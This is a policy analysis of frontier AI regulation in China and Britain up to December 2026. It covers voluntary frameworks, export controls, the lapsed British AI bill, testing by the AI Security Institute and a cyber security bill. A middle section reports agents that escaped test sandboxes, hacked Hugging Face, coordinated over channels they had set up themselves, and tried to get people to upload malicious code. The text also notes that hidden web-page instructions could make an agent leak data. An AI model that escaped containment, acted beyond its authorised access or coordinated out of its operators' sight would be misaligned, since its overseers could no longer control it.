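The framework's provisions on loss of control and weapons would pass the test of target if they were legal duties, but a company can ignore the framework without breaking the law. The framework also still lists shared principles for catastrophic AI risks as something to be studied. It counts foreign export controls on chips and software among its safety risks, which shows how broadly Chinese policy can use the word "safety".

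### Statutes, plans and ethics committees

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the amended Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Its new article on AI took effect on 1 January 2026. The article says the state will support research, training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethics rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, concludes in its newsletter AI Safety in China that the article creates no new binding duties. The article may still help a ministry that later wants to write a rule on frontier AI, because the ministry can now cite a statute that mentions AI risk.

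China's national emergency plan, which the government revised in early 2025, includes AI safety among the risks that officials should watch. This matters for readiness because local governments and ministries base their own plans on the national one. But the plan organises the response to emergencies and doesn't require developers to find out beforehand whether a model is dangerous.

China's ethics review measures, in force since December 2023, apply earlier than its other rules on severe AI risks because they cover research, which the generative AI measures exempt. An institution that develops highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health must submit the project to an ethics committee and then to outside experts. This might cover an AI system for running a chemical plant. A general-purpose model has no particular setting during training, so its developer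 could reasonably argue that the outside expert review does not apply.

Biological and chemical misuse has received less official attention than loss of control. China's 2025 arms control white paper raised the combination of AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses. AI Safety in China points out that the white paper did not address other ways AI could help people make weapons or mount cyberattacks. None of the instruments in the table legally requires developers to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

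### What companies and researchers have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI safety commitments organised by an industry alliance with close ties to the state. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models with red teams, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier safety. They did not promise to stop at any stated level of danger, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking the commitments.

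Researchers went further. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a level of risk that nobody should accept. Together they create three zones:

- In the green zone, a developer can release the model and keep monitoring it.
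- In the yellow zone, it needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release.
- In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

The laboratory then tested recent models in seven areas, including cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception. It found none in the red zone, but could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. A severe-risk test should work like this one, which measures dangerous abilities and ends in a decision about release. But the laboratory cannot make other developers take the test or act on the result.

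Some developers have acted voluntarily. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* in 2026 mention a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, limits on cyberattacks in Kimi and a new safety department at ByteDance. But the newsletter's monitoring results in May showed that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

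China has institutions that could make voluntary testing more serious. CAICT, a state think tank, runs safety assessments and invites companies to register for them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. An invitation will mostly attract developers that expect to do well. CAICT's earlier tests of coding models found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The China AI Safety and Development Association brings together leading experts, but *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) identifies obstacles to turning its ambition into influence.

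### Standards for agents

Official concern about agents grew quickly in early 2026 because of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Chinese users nicknamed the lobster. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The manual passed a million views on one social network, according to AI Safety in China.

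After making agents one of six priorities for its 2026 safety work, TC260 released a 90-page report on their security, which is summarised in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report deals mainly with near-term failures such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and errors that spread between agents. It also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which are relevant to loss of control. TC260 would prioritise six of the eight proposed standards over the next one or two years, probably starting with a general security framework.

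These standards would become binding if the CAC made them part of registration, as it did with the content standard. Until then, China has no binding test of whether an operator can stop an AI agent that can use a computer.

### The missing AI law

China was closer to having a general AI law in 2023 than it is now. The State Council, the central government, listed a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans among the bills it was preparing to send to the legislature. The 2025 plan replaced it with a vaguer reference to legislative work to support the healthy development of AI.

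Scholars had meanwhile drafted their own AI laws. A 2023 model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would have required permits for AI on a "negative list" of higher-risk products and services. In 2024, a group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law proposed special duties for "critical AI", including some powerful general-purpose models. Either text could have provided the legal basis for a frontier safety duty. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that experts were still producing draft AI laws, which suggests that the question is open but the government has not settled on a text.

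Chinese supporters of delaying a broad AI law usually argue that the technology changes too quickly for a statute to stay current, and that such a law could burden developers before anyone knows which duties are worth having. Narrower rules on labels, AI companions or data can deal with problems as they appear. The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law follows this approach by adding a provision to an existing law instead of creating a new one.

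TC260 makes a similar case in the official framework. It wants regulators to be tolerant of AI research and use, leave room for mistakes and use "sandboxes", in which companies try new products under supervision. The framework describes governance that improves as the technology develops.

The argument about speed is a good reason to leave details such as compute thresholds to lower-ranking rules, but a weaker reason to have no duty at all. A short statute could require developers to test for catastrophic abilities and let a ministry update the tests. The burden would be small if the duty applied only to the few companies with the most capable models. Unlike a voluntary framework, a general law would have to settle which ministry may stop a model and on what grounds.

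### Export controls on 23 AI technologies

China's most specific binding measure on frontier AI is a proposed expansion of its export controls. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November.

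The licensing rules were still a draft, but a temporary registration duty began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. The duty also covers exports already under way. On the form, the company must state who is involved and give the technology's destination, intended use and expected value.

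The draft defines advanced models and agents in unusual detail, according to Nanfengchuang's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in a Chinese current affairs magazine. The core technology of a model is restricted if it meets any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first number is the same as South Korea's, but South Korea's three conditions apply together. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

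6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is less than a tenth of the compute threshold. It would escape the South Korean safety duty and still fall under the Chinese restriction because of its size. The ranking condition also catches a small model that performs unusually well, although it depends on who does the ranking.

One condition for agents covers those that can break a task into at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing it up and at least 90% success on each subtask. Other conditions cover systems of 60 or more agents working together, and agents that can use 200 or more outside tools. The first of these is a lower bar than it sounds. If an agent has to complete all 20 steps, and each succeeds 90% of the time independently of the others, its chance of finishing the whole task is

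0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

or about one in eight. The draft would restrict such an agent even though it failed most of its longest tasks.

A smaller group of technologies could not leave China at all. These include techniques for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, models trained on the state's "core data", and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or sensitive government work.

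### Safety, security or industry

The commerce ministry's spokesperson gave safety as the first reason for the AI controls. The spokesperson said that terrorists, criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical systems, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. The ban on exporting that technology can therefore reasonably be considered a safety rule, although it does not stop companies from developing the technology in China. The same package would ban exports of some techniques for working with pathogens. This could reduce biological risk, but it applies to biotechnology and does not restrict the information about pathogens that a chatbot can provide.

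The controls on a powerful large model depend on how a Chinese developer makes it available abroad. If the developer offers the model through a website, app or API, the controls do not apply. If it publishes the parameters, it gets an automatic licence, which the spokesperson said involves almost no wait. If it installs a closed model on a foreign customer's own servers, it needs a licence, which an official may refuse.

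The draft is stricter about selling a private copy of a model to a foreign company, which gives that company technology its competitors lack, than about releasing a model openly. Someone worried about misuse would probably be stricter about open release, because users can remove an open model's safeguards, as TC260's framework points out, while the seller of a private copy at least knows the customer.

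The published examples support this interpretation. Nanfengchuang lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as models with more than 2 trillion parameters. The open versions of the first two would be largely unaffected, as would DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the global top ten. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the restriction would apply to it. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the duty began. That leaves little time to examine seriously what a model can do, and the form does not require such an examination.

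Much of the design stems from Meta's deal to buy Manus, a company that developed its AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to the purchase in December 2025, for $2–2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks, prohibited the purchase in April 2026 and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. The duty to register a change to foreign ownership would let officials learn of similar deals before they close.

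AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the proposal as part of the contest with Washington, and Nanfengchuang describes a new stage in which "technological sovereignty" comes first. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) similarly reports that Chinese analysts believe the catalogue protects national security and stops core technologies from leaving the country. The draft also includes twelve solar technologies, which pose no comparable danger to the public. On balance, the controls mainly serve security and industry, though a few items also serve safety.

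The draft export rules were milder than some developers had feared. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reported in July that officials had been discussing limits with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance since June. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that Beijing has reasons to leave open models alone, because they bring Chinese companies users, investment and talent, and put pressure on American rivals' prices. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, thinks officials may still introduce "tiered governance", which would treat open models differently according to risk (*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*). A tier based on dangerous abilities would do far more for safety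 than the draft export rules.

### Soft rules first, or growth first

One plausible explanation for the gap between what Chinese documents warn about and what Chinese law requires is that voluntary rules usually come first in China. *AI Policy in China*, a talk by Concordia AI, describes a long tradition of trying policies locally before adopting them nationally. It counts six provinces and cities with policies on large models, most of which promote development but also mention safety testing. Similarly, the test standard for registration began as a committee's technical document in 2024 and became a national standard in 2025.

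Several events of 2026 support this explanation. AI Safety in China noted in February that state media had mentioned loss of control after a study session for the top leadership. In September, the CAC itself raised loss of control and biological risks, and Framework 3.0 replaced hypothetical dangers with reported incidents. The agent standards are in preparation, and the export draft shows that ministries can define a frontier model in a legal text when they want to. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has avoided new binding law and uses the yearly updates instead, which is consistent with a regulator still learning what to require.

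The other explanation is that economic growth has taken priority. TC260's latest framework calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", though it also treats preventing risk as the starting point and goal of governance. CAICT's safety report acknowledged that more general AI could lead to loss of control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The final rules on AI companions were easier on industry than the draft. Open models received their exemption in the same autumn that officials warned about them.

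Scott Singer of Carnegie sees a "surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading American and Chinese developers. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, objects in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that the Party's goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do. It adds that parts of the state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Even a binding Chinese rule on severe risks might therefore come with more control over speech.

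The timing favours the growth explanation. The CAC had a binding rule in force within nine months of ChatGPT raising the prospect of uncensored answers, but no comparable rule on loss of control exists more than two years after TC260 first wrote about it. Some of the delay is understandable, because a test for deception may be harder to write than a list of forbidden topics. But officials could add weapons and cyberattacks to the registration tests without a general law, so priorities explain the gap better than a shortage of drafts.

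## The British bill from 2023 to December 2026

The British government has never published a draft of its promised law on frontier AI. Official papers and speeches show when ministers promised the law and when they changed their plans, but most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from party statements and press reports. These deserve less weight than a published text, because ministers could drop any detail without explaining it to Parliament.

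### From no new law to law eventually

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government decided against a new AI statute for the time being. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a research paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the policy to 2022, when ministers told existing regulators to take a light approach to particular uses of AI and avoided regulating the technology itself.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the policy most fully in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, within their own fields. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, wrote that legislating too early would risk placing undue burdens on businesses. The only law under consideration was a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, which the department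 would drop if regulators applied them well without it. With or without this duty, the policy would not have created new duties for companies that train powerful models.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology changed its position in February 2024 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the consultation on the white paper. Officials still thought voluntary measures were right for the moment, but they expected every country to eventually need binding rules on the most capable general-purpose models.

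Their reasoning began with the weakness of regulating AI only through its uses. A flaw in one general-purpose model can cause harm in health care and recruitment at the same time, and the model's developer does not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit. The department gave the example of a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant because a foreign company trained the underlying model on biased data. Equality law would probably hold the firm liable, even though the firm can't fix the model. The same gap exists for severe harms, since a hospital or bank can't test whether the model it uses could help someone make a weapon.

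The department set five conditions for legislating:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- the government had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- binding rules would reduce the risks significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

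These are sensible considerations, but none is tied to a number or an event. A minister could say in any year that the conditions did not yet hold, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

The law firm Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* mentions persistent rumours that the Conservatives were already working on a bill to make the leading developers' voluntary commitments compulsory. If they were, they did not introduce it before the July 2024 election.

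### Labour's pledge

In opposition, Labour had promised to move faster. Its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, said developers of frontier AI would have to report plans to train models beyond certain capabilities, accept safety testing under independent oversight and keep their information secure. The party also planned to give the voluntary commitments legal force and to make frontier developers release their safety data, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*

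Labour published its manifesto on 13 June 2024, according to LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024). In its only sentence on AI regulation, which Computer Weekly quoted in full, Labour said it would introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes.

The new government softened the promise within weeks. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, ministers undertook only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The published text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), gives the names of planned bills in brackets beside most promises of a new law, but not beside this one. Euronews (2024) reported that many people had expected a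 bill similar to the EU's AI Act.

The wording still had one strength. It was aimed at people "working to develop" these models, so a bill that followed it could have covered a dangerous model that its developer had not released. South Korea's duty probably begins only when a company offers its model to others, and China's measures exempt models that a company keeps to itself.

### Two versions that never reached Parliament

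Ministers first planned a short bill for late 2024. According to The Guardian's *UK Delays Plans to Regulate AI* (2025), it would have made testing compulsory for large models such as those behind ChatGPT, but ministers had delayed it by February 2025.

Kyle, by then science secretary, had also promised to "shortly launch a consultation" on the proposals. PoliticsHome's opinion article *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill* complained that more than a year later he had not done so. According to the article, a written question asking the department when the consultation would appear had received no concrete answer. A consultation paper would normally have set out the proposed duties for comment, so its absence is one reason so little is known about them.

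In June 2025, ministers changed the plan to a larger bill that would probably cover copyright as well as safety, according to The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more 'comprehensive' bill* (2025). This tied a law for a handful of developers to a dispute that also involves publishers, musicians and artists. The department meanwhile insisted that Britain already regulated AI through its existing framework and that this framework could keep pace with the technology, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

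The larger bill did not appear either. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), delivered on 13 May, names 27 bills, none of them on frontier AI, and does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". One of them, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would affect AI companies by letting businesses test new products in regulatory sandboxes.

Members of the House of Lords asked for an explanation in a debate on 4 June, recorded in Hansard (2026), the official report of Parliament. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called the bill "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Lord Watson, from the governing Labour Party, asked why ministers had dropped it for a weaker approach. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied that AI has many uses and that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by regulators who know their sectors. When Lord Harper, a Conservative,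 pressed her on why the policy had changed, she gave much the same answer.

That answer did not address the question. Labour's pledge concerned a few very capable models, and the department had explained in 2024 why sector regulators could not deal with them properly. Harper made the minister's task easier by wrongly describing the pledge as cross-sector. Lloyd's word "most" left room for an exception for frontier models, but she did not say whether the government still wanted one.

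Keir Starmer's government ended the following month, and whatever officials had drafted for it lapsed. The science department had promised the bill. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished the department in his first week and divided its work among three others (Howse and Figueiredo, 2026, *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?*).

### What the bill would have required

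The accounts of the bill's contents come from different stages and different kinds of source.

| Version | Kind of source | What developers would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas of February 2024 | Government paper | Possibly disclose facts about training data, manage risks, meet corporate governance rules and act against misuse and bias |
| Labour's plans in opposition | Party statements | Report plans for very capable models, accept independent testing, keep information secure and release safety data |
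| Short bill planned for late 2024 | Press reports | Give large models to the AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing |
| Larger bill planned from June 2025 | Press reports | Meet safety and copyright rules, with no details known |

Compulsory testing was the most definite proposal. AISI needs developers' agreement to access their models, and a legal duty would have prevented them from refusing. But in 2024 the department wrote that AISI was not a regulator and would not declare any system "safe". If its tests revealed a dangerous capability, it would discuss safeguards with the developer and work with the existing regulators. A company could therefore have released a model despite alarming test results, unless the bill had also given someone the power to stop the release.

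Ministers never settled which models the law would cover. Early on, the department considered a threshold that combined training compute with tests of capability in risky areas, and that officials could adjust quickly. The department asked what such a "compound threshold" would look like but didn't say whether a model would have to meet both conditions, as in South Korea, or only one, as in China's draft export list. The law would cover a dangerous model trained with little compute only if meeting one condition were enough.

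A capability threshold would also have had the same weakness as South Korea's third condition, which is that someone must judge how dangerous a model is before the duty to test it begins. The department suggested forecasting capability, based partly on compute. Kyle's proposal that developers report their plans before training would have helped by letting officials decide in advance which models to examine.

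The bill's powers and penalties also remained undecided. In 2024 the department asked when it might be necessary to pause a model's development, whether certain capabilities should lead to controls on open release, and whether civil or criminal liability needed to change. The government never officially proposed a fine, a regulator or a power to withdraw a model. It was also unclear which harms the bill would cover. Kyle had spoken of misinformation and threats to elections as well as help for terrorists building weapons, so a bill based on his list might have mixed content control with rules against severe harm.

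### Bills from individual members

Members of either House can introduce their own bills, but these rarely become law without the government's support. Three members proposed AI bills that would do very different things.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative, has campaigned longest for AI legislation. He introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 and brought it back in March 2025. It would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators. In the June 2026 debate he again argued for legal principles covering every sector, "AI responsible officers" in businesses, labelling to protect intellectual property, and public engagement. He cited harm to benefit claimants, teachers, teenagers, and job applicants rejected by software without their knowledge. Those are real problems, but a law designed around them would do little about a model that helps someone attack a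 power grid or escapes its operators' control.

Lord Young, another Conservative, objected in the same debate that more red tape would favour large companies with compliance departments. He also cited Anthropic's decision to give its model Claude Mythos to AISI for evaluation as evidence that companies have a commercial reason to be careful. Watson, by contrast, argued that although Anthropic had chosen not to release Mythos to the public because of its dangerous capabilities, a company more interested in profit might release such a model. Watson's argument is stronger, because rules on severe harm exist mainly for companies that would not take precautions voluntarily.

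Lord Tarassenko, an independent crossbench peer, wanted to protect AISI, which was a unit within a government department. He warned that a future government could repurpose it or close it overnight. His bill would have made it an independent statutory body that tests advanced systems before and after release and advises Parliament as well as ministers. When he described the bill, he covered the institute's status and functions but did not mention a duty on companies to give it their models. The bill was not drawn in the ballot that gives some members' bills debating time. South Korea's safety institute already has a basis in statute.

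Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went furthest by introducing the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass people and escape their control. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November.

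Sobel's bill comes closer than the other two to regulating safety risks before they arise, because it addresses loss of control and would apply from the development stage. But a ban on superintelligence needs a test that developers can apply before such a system exists, and researchers have no agreed measure of when a model becomes superintelligent. A British ban would also leave developers free to build the system elsewhere, which is presumably why the letter also asked for a treaty.

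### The government's answer in the autumn

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued at Labour's party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

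The argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer who advises on AI, said Narayan overstated the law. A developer can train on material it owns or has licensed, and one that copies without permission mainly risks a civil claim from the owners. Copyright also depends on where the training happens. Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain over the training of an image generator, but dropped that part of its case after accepting there was no evidence that the training took place there. Most importantly, a shortage of British data centres offers no protection against a model that an American or Chinese company trains at home and British customers use online.

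Narayan sounded more open to a frontier law in his speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not say what would make a frontier law necessary. He also said he was proud to have banned the use of AI to create intimate images without consent. The 2024 manifesto had promised that ban in the same sentence as its commitment on powerful models, so the government had by then kept the part about deepfakes but not the part about powerful models.

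He also compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier child labour laws had gone largely unenforced. He argued that laws achieve little without expert institutions. That is true, but Parliament created those inspectors by statute and gave them rules to enforce, whereas AISI has experts but no such rules.

### Burnham's proposal for a Manchester Compact

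On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He called this a dangerous tipping point. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", an agreement among G20 countries with four guardrails:

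- people can direct AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first of these addresses loss of control far more directly than the King's Speech of 2024 did. The second and third overlap substantially with Labour's old plans for safety data and independent testing, but the legal form has changed. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, but his office's statement contains no threshold, penalty or promise of a frontier AI bill. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

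When a committee member asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. According to Business Quarter, he also accepted that the cyber security bill then before Parliament did not fully address the problems of AI. In September, a separate parliamentary committee on human rights had called for a comprehensive AI law with duties in proportion to risk. In its reply of 20 November, the government had stressed the role of existing regulators. The day after Burnham's appearance, the journalist Khan (2026) objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws".

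Burnham hopes to secure the compact at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he acknowledged that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner. If ministers wait for the summit before introducing a bill, they will do so at least three years and four months after the King's Speech that first promised one. That timing also depends on other governments. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, supports using the presidency to seek global guardrails but warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

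## What Britain uses instead of a frontier AI law

Britain relies mainly on testing and defence while it waits for an international agreement. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the models that companies agree to share, and the government pays to protect public services from AI-enabled attacks. In October 2026 ministers also proposed adding a clause on AI to a cyber security bill that was already in the House of Lords.

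### Testing by agreement

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to the written statement to Parliament *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). They measure what the most advanced models can do and test their safeguards, ideally before release. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit these early tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

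The tests also tell ministers how fast the technology is moving. In May 2026 AISI published results on cyber tasks, which the AI minister summarised for Parliament (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). The length of the tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Over a year, that is growth by a factor of

2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3.

On this trend, if a model could only handle one-hour tasks, its successor a year later could handle five-hour tasks, and most of the latest models were well above the trend. Test results therefore go out of date quickly, so AISI needs access to each new generation.

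The institute has no legal right to access models before release. Rowe writes in *MPs on AI* that even in the institute's first months, some developers did not give it that access. A Commons committee considered this a breach of what companies had agreed at the 2023 AI summit, and asked the next government to name any developer that had refused.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that AISI's access had again been under threat in 2026. Narayan said in his statement of 12 October that officials had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain" it. The talks ran from a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Narayan then announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not say how long AISI would have, or whether Google would wait for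 the results.

If the results are bad, AISI can tell the developer, suggest better safeguards and warn ministers, but it can't delay the release. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes Narayan telling developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This leaves the company to judge whether its own controls are adequate.

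If AISI found that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and the company still planned to release it three days later, the institute's best remaining option would be to go public. This could embarrass the company into waiting, but the company could also deny AISI access to its next model. Because AISI depends on companies' goodwill, it has a reason to keep its most serious disagreements with them private.

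Voluntary testing has advantages. Engineers may share more with fellow researchers who are trying to help than with inspectors who can fine their employer. A legal right of access would also be harder to enforce than it sounds, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Britain's main threat would be to keep a model off the British market, which would also hurt British users.

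These points are reasons to keep the cooperative relationship, but not reasons to leave it without legal backing. Even a rarely used legal power would change the discussion on that Monday, and companies that already cooperate would notice little difference.

### The agent incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in a letter to Narayan on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

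Narayan's statement to Parliament three days later covered incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. In each case, people had given an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little supervision. The agents did several things that their operators had not intended:

- One broke out of an isolated test environment through a software flaw that nobody had known about.
- Some gained access to real systems outside the test.
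- In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels they had set up themselves.
- Some tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code to the internet.

Narayan stressed that all of this happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. Some environments were misconfigured, and some of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some models had been told they were in a simulation, and kept acting as if they were after they reached the real internet. In AISI's own case, it had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI stopped the work, published the results of an investigation and began tightening its controls, including live monitoring of its evaluations.

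These facts make the incidents less sinister, but they also weaken the case for relying on voluntary precautions. According to Narayan, existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all of them. Two leading developers and the government's own experts had therefore failed to take precautions that were already available. If prevention was that easy, a legal duty to contain agents during tests would place little extra burden on careful developers.

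Narayan also told Parliament that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. Their compliance did not keep the agents out. The better place to stop the agents was the laboratory where they started, but British law placed no specific duty on a laboratory to contain an AI agent.

His answer to the incidents consisted mostly of money, guidance and a review of existing cyber security rules. On the day of his statement, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that some peers wanted to go further and give the government emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The objection quoted in the title is that this would solve only half the problem, because British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. The two halves are connected, because a minister will hesitate to switch off a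 model that hospitals and banks need to function.

### Protecting the likely victims

The government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. It has also set aside £210 million for the cyber security of public services and £90 million for the wider economy, though much of that spending would make sense even without frontier AI.

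Officials are also using AI for defence. In two pilot schemes, it helped find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code. In October Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme.

Defences of this kind, such as repairing a hospital computer, make attacks harder whether the attacker uses a Chinese open-weight model, an American commercial one or no AI at all. A British licensing law could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. For a country with few frontier developers of its own, this is probably the best argument for the government's approach.

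Britain's approach works less well for dangers other than software flaws. Engineers can repair a software flaw in days once they know about it, but a new vaccine takes far longer. The Cabinet Office warned that an incident involving runaway AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than those governments usually prepare for, but in October officials were still in the early stages of working out how to respond.

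### An AI clause in a cyber security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates regulations that protect essential services. In a parliamentary debate on the bill, published by Westminster Brief, a minister said the regulations cover operators in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with some digital service providers. The minister called this scope "precise" and said the government regulated only where it had to.

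Two peers, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, proposed a probing amendment to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* to find out whether its scope included AI models. Members use probing amendments to make a minister explain a bill. This one would have added "an AI product or service" to the definition of a relevant digital service.

On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could address AI cyber attacks and loss of control, including how organisations would report near misses. A week later the government tabled its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. Ministers would consult industry and add further rules through secondary legislation.

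*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes much wider powers. According to Smith, the government could inspect AI companies, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and impose sanctions on those that refuse. Smith writes that the clause would cover AI companies anywhere in the world.

The bill's reach depends largely on its rules for "critical suppliers", which Smith identifies as the way developers would come under the regime. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a law firm's briefing, explains that regulators could designate particular businesses that supply goods or services directly to a regulated organisation. A designated business would then have its own duties.

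| Situation | Could a regulator designate the developer? |
|---|---|
| An American developer sells a hospital access to its model | Yes, if the supply meets the criteria for being critical |
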